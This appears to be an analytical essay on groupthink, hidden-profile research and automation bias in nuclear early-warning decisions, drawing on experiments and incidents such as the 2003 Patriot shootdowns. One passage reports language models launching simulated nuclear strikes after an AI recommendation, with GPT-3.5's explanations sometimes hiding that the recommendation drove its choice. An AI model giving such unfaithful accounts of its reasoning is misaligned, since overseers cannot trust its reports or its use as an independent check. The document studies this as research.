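Roderick Kramer re-examined the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that Janis had exaggerated the desire to preserve cohesion and underrated politics, and that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options largely by the possible damage to their political standing and reputations. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) ​describes Kramer's view more gently, as a claim that the motive to keep political power may itself produce groupthink. The difference matters in practice because a devil's advocate can expose a flaw in an invasion plan but cannot remove the political damage a president would suffer by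 cancelling it.

The two explanations can also work together, since advisers who know that a president fears looking weak have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another reading, in which a "runaway norm" escalated within the group. Each account can explain why the advisers approved a bad plan, so their approval alone cannot show which is correct.

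### The case against the full theory

Janis set out to explain fiascos, so he started with cases of them. Aldag and Fuller argue that this makes it impossible to learn even what causes fiascos, because the same symptoms may be just as common before successes. Hindsight can also mislead, since people who know that a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the group made it badly. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They found twice as many statements that indicated groupthink as indicated its absence, and the proportion indicating groupthink rose in the last day before launch. Aldag and Fuller reply that any group nearing a decision converges on an answer, and Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged that other theories of poor decision-making might fit the same statements.

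In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to test the historical cases. They studied ten decisions using a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of descriptions by how well they fit the group. They then compared each result with ideal patterns of groupthink and of vigilant deliberation. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his main cases. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the groupthink pattern, which is some evidence that the coders were not simply finding groupthink in every decision that turned out badly. However, the coders relied on accounts by historians and other writers who knew the outcomes.

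Tetlock and colleagues also tested the theory's causal links. Faults in organisation and procedure predicted the striving for agreement, but cohesion and a stressful situation did not. Esser notes that McCauley's analysis also found no support for cohesion as a predictor. McCauley could hardly have found such support, because all of his cases, including the two without groupthink, involved cohesive groups under threat.

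Experiments, which can vary cohesion deliberately, also give little support to the idea that it causes groupthink. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found weak effects at best. In one, by Carrie Leana in 1985, members of *less* cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis predicted. In 1994, Mullen and colleagues published a meta-analysis of nine studies that found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality, though their data suggested that cohesion based on personal liking might harm decisions in large groups.

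Experiments have given more support to the theory's claim about leadership. In several of them, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer options. Aldag and Fuller think part of this result is true almost by definition, since a leader who closes off discussion will get less of it. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to comply without being persuaded. They adopted the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private than members of other groups did.

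*A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model* (Park, 2000) is the broadest laboratory test of the theory. Park measured all 24 variables in Janis's model in 64 groups of four people, and videotaped and analysed their discussions. Only two of the 23 predicted relationships held. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, adds that seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction to the one predicted, which leaves fourteen with no clear effect. Park called the predictions "only partially correct", which Aldag considers far too favourable.

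A defender of Janis could fairly object that he was writing about close colleagues under severe stress, and the laboratory studies did not test such groups. Park assembled his groups for the experiment, and the other studies used students with no shared history working on hypothetical problems with no lives at stake. Aldag and Fuller accept that few experiments reproduced Janis's conditions. Evidence from working teams is scarce, but *The organizational application of groupthink and its limitations in organizations* covers teams facing impending crises. Their groupthink symptoms fell into two clusters, one associated with better performance and the other with no significant relation to it. Shared confidence may help a team that has to act quickly, even if it would harm a team still deciding what to do.

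The theory is also hard to refute because people mean different things by it. Turner and Pratkanis distinguish a strict reading, in which groupthink requires every one of Janis's conditions, from an additive one, in which each further condition makes groupthink worse. They knew of no published study that supported either reading. Current evidence fits better with a loose reading, in which the effects depend on the particular combination of conditions, but that reading predicts very little. Janis wanted the strict reading and wrote in 1989 that an investigator should find practically all the symptoms, along with their causes and consequences.

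Poor decision-making procedure still matters, even if the rest of the groupthink model is wrong. Herek, Janis and Huth scored American presidents' handling of 19 international crises and found that more procedural defects were associated with worse outcomes for the United States and more international conflict. In *Decision-Making during Crisis*, Beckner compared Kennedy's handling of Cuba in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and Vietnam, and found poorer procedures in the cases with more signs of groupthink. Janis counted poor procedure as part of groupthink, so Beckner's finding is weak support for the theory. The advice to consider several options and look for contrary evidence does not depend on group cohesion being the cause of poor procedure.

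### Facts that only one person knows

Research on "hidden profiles" gives a better-supported account than groupthink theory of how capable people make poor decisions together. In a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour one option, while all the facts combined favour another. Members can find the better option only by sharing what each of them alone knows.

Suppose three officers must judge whether an alarm is real. All three know the same four facts suggesting an attack. Another six facts suggest a fault, and each officer knows a different two of them. If every fact carries equal weight, each officer alone has four reasons to believe the alarm and two to doubt it, but together they have six reasons to doubt it.

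Discussion may not correct the mistake, even without any pressure to agree, because a fact that several people know is more likely to come up. If each officer independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one officer has a 30 percent chance of coming up. For a fact known to all three, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. On average, the officers would hear 2.6 of the four facts pointing to an attack and only 1.8 of the six pointing to a fault.

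In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) simulated a political caucus. Each member read incomplete descriptions of the candidates, which made the best candidate look worse than he was. The members of each group together had enough information to correct this impression, but the groups mostly failed to do so. Stasser and Titus proposed that discussion favours both information that members hold in common and information that supports their existing preferences.

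In a later experiment, reported in *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member received half of the information, and the experimenters divided the rest evenly among the three. The groups talked more about what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

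Social rewards add to the bias toward shared information. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that people see a colleague as more capable when that colleague mentions something they already know. Leaders, experts and people of high status have less need to prove themselves, so they more readily bring up facts the rest of the group doesn't know.

Friendship can help a group decide well, which Janis's theory would not lead one to expect. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify a culprit from evidence about a case. Groups of strangers did best when every member had the same evidence. But when each member held unique clues, groups that included people who knew one another did better, because they pooled their information while strangers merely added up their opinions. This is mildly reassuring for a nuclear staff,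 since officers who have worked together may be more willing to mention an odd reading that only they have seen.

These experiments also have limits, because their designers choose the correct answer and hide the facts that lead to it. In real life, a fact that only one person knows may be wrong or trivial. The experiments show that groups are bad at using scattered information, but they don't measure how often information in a crisis is scattered in a way that hides the right answer.

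### Groupthink and rank in nuclear decisions

A nuclear alarm is a poor match for the setting Janis had in mind. An American president can act alone, so the advisers do not have to reach a consensus. They may speak by telephone for a few minutes, with duty officers whom some of them do not know. That leaves little time to develop a shared illusion about the plan, although they may bring one from earlier work. In a crisis lasting days or weeks, a small circle could form around the president, much as one did in 1962. But Messmer and colleagues warn against generalising from the 1962 crisis, because so much depended on Kennedy's and Khrushchev's personalities and on the military balance of the time.

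In a short conference, deference to rank seems a more likely problem than cohesion. Schlesinger's silence and the private disagreement in Leana's groups both fit this explanation. Deference may also explain why an officer on the *Vincennes* voiced a doubt once and did not press it, though his captain was also busy with the gunboats. An officer who has told a superior something once may feel unable to insist, whether or not the crew is cohesive.

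Rank can make it harder for a group to learn what only one member knows. A junior operator may be the only person who has seen that a signal appeared just once, but is also among those with the least standing to make an unwelcome remark. Military procedure can offset this by making it someone's duty to report. When SAC's and NORAD's screens showed different information in June 1980, the officers did not need courage to mention it, because comparing displays was part of their job.

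It is less clear how well a remote conference handles facts that nobody has a duty to report. *Information, Influence and Technology in Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which groups used different media to choose a company for investment. Most groups failed to identify the best one. Groups were most likely to identify it when they met face to face and were told to rank the companies instead of picking one. They were also more likely to consider the best company if at least one member had preferred it before the discussion. Choosing an investment is very different from assessing a missile warning, but the experiment gives some reason to ask advisers to compare explanations for an alarm, including a fault, before anyone recommends a response.

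Most of Janis's remedies take too long for such a conference. Nobody can set up a rival group or hold a second-chance meeting while missiles may be in flight. A president could still withhold a preference and ask each adviser for one fact that the others have not mentioned. Six advisers speaking for thirty seconds each would take three minutes, which is all the time available at the low end of the range in Robert Gates's memoir. A standing rule that officers report doubts along with their assessment would take less time, because the president would hear the doubts in the first briefing.

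Groupthink in Janis's sense is more plausible in the offices where people prepare for a crisis. Planners who work together for years decide which attacks to expect, how much time to assume a president will have and which options to offer. They work in secret, often share a professional background and have time to become close-knit, so several of Janis's conditions are present, though that does not prove that their judgment suffers. They also have time to use his remedies. If they agree too easily on a mistaken assumption, it may stay in the plans for years, and a president would have only a few minutes to notice it in a crisis.

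## Automation bias and when relying on a machine is an error

An adviser in a nuclear conference may defer to a computer's assessment much as a junior officer defers to a general. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the assessment is. Reliance on a machine is automation bias only when it gives the machine more weight than the evidence warrants. An officer who believes a warning because the system is usually right and nothing contradicts it has good reason to do so.

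The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work on automation bias, often with flight simulators. In 1996 they described it as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) quote in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In other words, people use the machine's answer as a mental shortcut instead of examining the evidence. Mosier and Skitka's description is about how a person reaches a judgment, while the definition in terms of weight compares the judgment with the evidence. Someone may skip the check and still give the answer about the right weight, because the machine is nearly always right.

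Complacency is too little monitoring of the machine or of whatever it monitors. An operator can be complacent for a whole shift without making a wrong decision, if nothing goes wrong. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will do its job. People can trust a machine without using it, and they can rely on one they distrust when they have no time to do anything else. Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish trust, which grows from knowledge or shared experience, from confidence, which can rest on outside evidence such as test results. A president who has never worked with a warning system could have confidence in it but could hardly trust it in this sense.

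Automation bias can lead to errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, warning software might discard a real missile's radar track as debris, and the duty officer, seeing no alert, might never open the radar data that show it. In a commission error, people act on wrong machine advice despite contrary evidence. SAC's duty officer would have made this error in June 1980 if he had reported the missiles on his display as an attack after NORAD's staff told him their own screens were clear.

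### The simulated-flight experiment

People also miss things without machines, so an omission error might just be ordinary inattention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing people with and without an automated aid. Skitka gives fuller figures in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol centred on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a coloured marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events across eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each.

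Half the students had an aid that displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended what to do. It was correct for 88 events, silent for six and wrong for six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students could therefore know that the instruments were right whenever the aid disagreed with them.

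| Events | Number | Average score with aid | Average score without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | no advice to follow |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag, whereas students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but their average number of misses implies 59 percent.) When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it 65 percent of the time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong recommendations, and 23 percent followed all six.

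The scoring was lenient on the six silent events, because any button press counted as noticing, even a wrong one. This may partly explain why the unaided students did so much better on those events than on the other 88. It does not explain the gap between the two groups, because the same rule applied to both.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave five more correct responses on average than students without it, though the unaided students did better where the aid failed. The article's abstract says that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Whether the aid was worth having depends on how much harm the errors do. If every event matters equally, five extra correct responses are a clear gain, but in early warning a single failure could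 outweigh all of them.

A student who always followed the aid and never looked at an instrument would have scored 88. The aided students scored barely higher than that, although they had perfectly accurate instruments to check.

They relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it was about 82 percent reliable, both in noticing events and in recommending the right response, when the true figure was 94 percent. It therefore helps to distinguish trust from reliance. Students who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

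The participants were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake, and the aid failed far more often than a mature warning system would. Modern AI also does much more than monitor gauges. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and describe research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited. The experiment is good evidence that an aid can cause people to miss what they would otherwise have seen, but its error rates are a poor estimate of how often this would happen at a command post.

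### Failing to look at the evidence

A student who followed a wrong recommendation may have read the gauge but believed the computer, or may never have read the gauge. To find out which, Skitka gave other students written scenarios that included the readings from both. In one, 70 students imagined piloting an aircraft that smelled of smoke. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was, varying the figures, and asked which engine they would turn off.

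Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, which indicates almost no preference. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when the two were equal, they split about evenly. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but overall the group did not favour the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to check the instruments, rather than from checking them and dismissing their readings.

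She drew that conclusion indirectly, from people reading about emergencies and not from a record of where the simulator students looked. It fits well with Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both problems. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model that links them through attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

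On this account, the joystick task in Skitka's experiment used up participants' attention, and they naturally neglected the gauges, which the aid was already monitoring. They then made omission errors when the aid failed to alert them and commission errors when it gave wrong messages. Attention can also fail when a person looks at a reading without registering that it contradicts the machine.

A more reliable machine can make automation bias worse, because people who check it rarely find anything. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on reviewing safety evidence for nuclear plants, Stein (2026) argues that an aid with 95 percent accuracy may cause its most serious failures after reviewers have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Someone who checks such an aid finds an error about once in twenty checks. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would be once in a thousand, and few people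 would keep checking carefully. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulators yet, because they are only beginning to use such tools.

### What an alarm is worth

Deciding whether an officer gave a warning too much weight requires some idea of the right weight. Bayes' rule supplies one. Let *p* be the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* the share of cases without an attack in which it raises a false alarm. The chance that an alarm is real is then

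P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose a system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of cases where there is no attack. These rates and the prior chances below are invented. In a quiet period, the prior chance of an attack might be 1 in 100,000. Out of 10 million cases, 100 would be attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real. In a grave crisis, the prior chance might be 1 in 100. Out of 10,000 cases, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about ten false alarms, so about 91 percent of alarms would be real.

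The system is equally accurate in both situations, so an officer cannot judge how far to believe it from its accuracy alone. Other evidence matters just as much. Suppose that in the quiet period the officer has a radar that is as accurate as the first system and errs independently of it. If the radar also reports an attack, the chance of an attack rises from 1 percent to about 91 percent. If the radar should have detected the missiles by now and shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. An officer who still believed there was an attack would then be making a commission error.

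A bad outcome does not prove bias, because even well-judged beliefs are sometimes wrong. In the crisis, an alarm has a ten in eleven chance of being real, so an officer who believes it will be wrong one time in eleven. An inquiry into that error will find that the officer accepted a machine's false warning, even though the officer weighed the evidence correctly. Conversely, in the quiet period, an officer who feels certain of an attack because the screen shows one is biased even if missiles then land.

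The same caution applies to some medical evidence. Stein reports that in several experiments, clinicians who saw automated advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Some of them probably deferred too readily. But a doctor who is right 60 percent of the time and sensibly defers to a program that is right 90 percent of the time will sometimes give up a correct answer.

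People can also act on an alarm without believing it. The right action depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be as well as on the chance of an attack. A 1 percent chance is enough reason to telephone another command post, and perhaps to have bomber crews start their engines, but not to launch. SAC's order to start engines in June 1980 is therefore weak evidence that anyone believed the display.

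Skitka's reactor scenario shows how easily belief and action are confused. Sixty-one students imagined supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. They tended to follow whichever source favoured a shutdown, especially if continuing to run an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. Skitka calls this a bias towards action, but a shutdown can be sensible even when the core is probably not overheating. Suppose the core was as likely as not to be overheating beforehand, a computer that is 80 percent reliable indicates overheating, and gauges that are 90 percent reliable show nothing wrong. If the two sources err independently, there is still a 31 percent chance that the core is overheating, which is enough to justify a shutdown. The case would be weaker with a lower prior chance, but Skitka did not give the students one.

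The inputs to Bayes' rule are hard to estimate for early warning. No country has detected a nuclear missile attack, so analysts have to estimate *d* from simulations and other kinds of launches. Even if those were good substitutes, testers would need about 300 independent trials without a miss to be 95 percent confident that a system detects at least 99 percent of attacks. Showing that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases without a false alarm. Peacetime operation provides plenty of cases, but damaged sensors, unusual military traffic or deliberate deception may raise the rate in a crisis. If it rose to 1 percent, an alarm in the crisis example would have a 50 percent chance of being real instead of 91 percent.

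The prior chance of an attack is even harder to estimate. There is no record of past attacks from which to calculate it, so officers have to judge it from politics and intelligence. They are right to take an alarm more seriously when war seems likely, but outside observers can find it hard to distinguish this from the misreading by officers on edge that Scott Sagan feared.

### Relying on a machine too little

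Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, giving a machine's output less weight than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn describe it as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence for relying on it. They cite research in which people trusted a system less after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. People who are very confident in their own ability may also reject good advice.

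Repeated false alarms could plausibly have this effect on warning officers, as Harold Brown worried in 1980. But when nearly all alarms are false, dismissing them is usually correct. An officer who has rightly dismissed a hundred alarms would show algorithm aversion only by dismissing the next one despite credible evidence for it, such as radar confirmation.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a case involving the Navy's Aegis combat system as harmful bias against automation. The air-defence adviser on the *Vincennes* relied on his colleagues' reports instead of his console, which had the same effect as such a bias. It is less clear that his reasons fit the definition, because someone who never looks at a machine's output has not judged it inadequate.

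Both errors are failures of calibrated reliance, which means following a machine's advice to the degree that its reliability in the case at hand justifies. The aid in Skitka's experiment gave correct instructions 94 percent of the time, but a student who gave every instruction 94 percent credence would have been poorly calibrated, because checking an instruction against the gauges showed with certainty whether it was right. An average acceptance rate doesn't show whether people distinguish good advice from bad, since a crew could accept the right number of alarms overall while believing too many false ones and dismissing too many real ones.

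Calibrated reliance does not require people to check everything. A check is worthwhile if the chance that it will reveal an error, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, outweighs the drawbacks of making it. With nuclear weapons, the possible harm is so great that taking ten seconds to compare two displays is nearly always worthwhile. Under a deadline, the main drawback of a check is that it leaves the officer no time for some other check, so the order of checks matters.

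### Whether bias has a meaning when reliability is unknown

A critic could object that nobody knows how reliable a nuclear warning system would be in a real crisis, so there is no standard for judging how much an officer should rely on it. Calling an officer biased would then mean only that the decision turned out badly.

The objection does not affect experiments like Skitka's, where the researchers decide when the machine fails. It is stronger outside the laboratory, but people who don't know a system's reliability can still hold beliefs about it that fit the evidence well or badly. Suppose officers think false-alarm rates of 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely. With the crisis prior of 1 in 100 and the same detection rate, they should then believe there is about a 66 percent chance that an alarm is real. An officer who felt 99 percent sure would be treating the lower rate as an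 established fact. Over-reliance in this sense depends on what the officer had reason to believe, so it can be identified without knowing the true rate.

Researchers can also detect a preference for machines without knowing how reliable any real machine is. They can give people the same evidence, with the same stated reliability, but tell some that it came from a computer and others that it came from another source. If the first group gives it more weight, the difference is due to the label. Skitka's scenarios worked in a similar way and showed no such preference on average. This is evidence against one version of automation bias, a general belief that computers know better. It leaves attention and delegation as the only explanations for the failure to check.

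In some real cases, relying on a machine was an error under any plausible estimate of its reliability. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British Post Office branches. Even without knowing the system's error rate, people could see that a fault was more likely than theft by hundreds of local managers. Those who accepted the system's figures also had substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

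Nuclear alarms will often be less clear-cut. If reasonable estimates of the prior chance of an attack and the false-alarm rate give a likelihood anywhere between 20 and 95 percent, an investigator has no grounds for calling an officer biased for believing 60 or 90 percent. Mosier and Skitka's definition helps somewhat, because an investigator who doesn't know how reliable the machine was can still establish whether the officer looked at the evidence. But skipping a check is sometimes the right use of scarce time. The investigator can also ask whether anyone had tested the system well enough to tell the officer how far to trust it. If not, much of the fault lies with the people who put it into service.

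## Experiments and incidents in which people followed or rejected machine advice

In her written scenarios, Skitka told people how reliable a machine was. A warning officer is more likely to learn this by watching the machine get things right over many shifts. Burga (2024), in *AI nuclear integration*, summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested how such a track record affects people's judgment in a simulated nuclear crisis.

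### A simulated crisis with North Korea

Burga's 113 participants faced five fictional confrontations between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. The indicators ranged from reassuring reports of no abnormalities to alarming ones, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that could mean the enemy had moved to secure channels before an attack. After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

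One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that Burga had manipulated, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data. For one of them, the AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome in all four opening scenarios. For the other, it failed once, reporting an unreasonably high risk in a quiet situation. In the fifth scenario, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

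| Group | People | Launched in the fifth scenario | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| AI right in all four earlier scenarios | 35 | 11 | 31.4% |
| AI wrong in one earlier scenario | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |

(The counts follow from Burga's percentages and the total of 113, which fit only one set of group sizes.)

People whose AI had always been right launched more than three times as often as people without an AI. They also estimated a higher risk of attack, so the AI had changed their beliefs as well as their actions. People whose AI had failed once before launched about as often as people without one. This result matters for training, although the failure these participants had seen was of the same kind as the one they later had to catch.

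The groups were small. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the reliable AI and no AI runs from roughly 4 to 40 percentage points, so the experiment is decent evidence that the AI had an effect but gives only a very imprecise estimate of its size.

Burga calls the difference automation bias, which is right only if people gave the AI more weight than it deserved. There are good reasons to think they did. The assessment drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it was not a second source of evidence, as a radar would be. Four correct assessments are also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is right only 80 percent of the time will get four in a row about 41 percent of the time. But participants had about four seconds per indicator and mostly knew little about the subject, so they might reasonably suspect that a specialised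 program had detected something they had missed. Launching a nuclear first strike on that suspicion is harder to defend, because even the AI's estimate left a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming.

About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7 percent reported any in nuclear security. Burga tested only one scenario, so its wording may have influenced the result. The experiment also had no group that received the same warning from a human analyst. People might have followed a confident colleague just as readily, in which case the problem would be deference to advice in general.

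Burga argues that the effect could be larger or smaller in a real crisis. People might check more carefully with millions of lives at stake, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But a real operator would be under more stress, might have to consider thousands of indicators instead of 25, and might have seen the system work for years.

Burga also ran the scenarios on two language models, ten times per condition. GPT-3.5 never launched in the final scenario without the AI's assessment, but launched in nine of ten runs with the consistently reliable AI. GPT-4's launches rose from none to four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation did not mention the AI's assessment and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. Both models are several generations old, and Burga did not vary the instructions, so the rates are weak evidence about current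 systems. But the results suggest a weakness in using one model to check another. If the second model can see the first one's answer, its agreement may add little evidence that the answer is right, and its explanation may not reveal where its own answer came from.

### Friend or enemy?

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment that included the comparison with human advice that Burga's lacks. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had to compare each aircraft's wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape with a guide. They did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or completely obscured.

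After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. The experimenters described the source as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing, and they randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

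The main measure was how often people switched. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people knew more about it. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it. In their statistical model, people with the least background in AI switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. (Background combined factual knowledge, everyday familiarity and direct experience.)

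The pattern fits the prediction, but switching is not the same as automation bias. People averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would produce 2.5. Anyone doing that badly has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. The advice was right only half the time, but participants could not have known that. A low switching rate doesn't show good judgment either, because someone who ignores all advice never switches.

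A smaller result in the appendix is better evidence that background helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had scored below 60 percent when practicing and counted how often their switches corrected a mistake instead of creating one. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches were corrections, the share expected if they had guessed and then switched blindly. Among those with the most background, the figure was nearly 70 percent. But few people were at the top end, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

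Skill, or perceived skill, also affected how often people switched their answers. People with no correct practice answers switched after AI advice more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for people with perfect scores. The high scorers were also more influenced by how the experimenters described the algorithm, switching about 20 percent of the time when it was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was not.

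People switched their answers more often on the human analyst's advice when both advisers were well tested, but more often on the algorithm's advice when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a poorly trained person. If so, people could trust a new warning system more than a new officer before either has proved reliable.

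### West Point cadets and the public

Members of the public are a poor stand-in for soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets training to become Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25.

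| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched after advice from AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switched after advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
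| Rejected correct AI advice, share of easier trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at easier trials in which the AI was wrong. They chose the easier trials because participants could see the aircraft's features well enough to check the advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, they estimated the chance of following the advice at 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are about twice those in the table, mainly because they leave out trials in which the AI was right.

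Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the young public sample barely distinguished between the two. Both groups treated AI and human advice almost alike. The lack of a human adviser in Burga's experiment therefore looks important, because without that comparison a researcher could easily mistake ordinary deference for a particular tendency to defer to machines.

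The table suggests that cadets were just as likely as the public to reject good advice, but the comparison is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. With advice right or wrong at random, that should leave about 780 trials for the public and 260 for the cadets. They report 1,592 and 516, close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice. If the count includes trials in which the AI confirmed a correct answer, people who kept that answer appear to have rejected good advice. The same mixture would tend to understate the cadets' advantage with bad advice, because their first answer was more often correct and so could be abandoned for a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

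It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues point to military education and West Point's teaching about AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, whereas in the public sample agreement was ahead by 27 points. But neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted errors once the statistical model accounted for which group a person belonged to. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and five practice rounds measure that skill too crudely for a statistical adjustment to remove the difference completely. The public sample had taken the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI a daily topic, and most of them were from other countries. Attending West Point may have made people less likely to follow bad advice, or the academy may attract and select people who already were.

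Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a study of radiologists looking for cancer. When an AI gave a wrong result, accuracy fell from around 80 percent to about 22 percent among less experienced radiologists, and to 45 percent among the most experienced.

Different kinds of experience may therefore have opposite effects. Knowing about AI seems to make people somewhat more discerning, and skill at the task lets them compare the advice with their own judgment. But a long run of success with one machine can make people follow it when it is wrong, as happened in Burga's experiment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI grow, which is plausible if people also see the systems fail.

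All three aircraft and crisis experiments tested people individually at a screen, and none used serving warning officers. They also did not cover omission errors, because participants always had to give an answer whether or not the machine raised an alert. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul describe a workshop that came closer to real conditions, using a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Its participants included military advisers and behavioural scientists.

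### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers operating Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, faced a real version of the aircraft task during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, including a British Tornado, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft.

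Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe two Patriot modes that give people different amounts of control. In automatic engagement mode, the system identifies threats and fires at those that meet set criteria unless someone stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, but a person has to order the attack. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and the human in the loop confirmed an attack on an aircraft that the system had misidentified.

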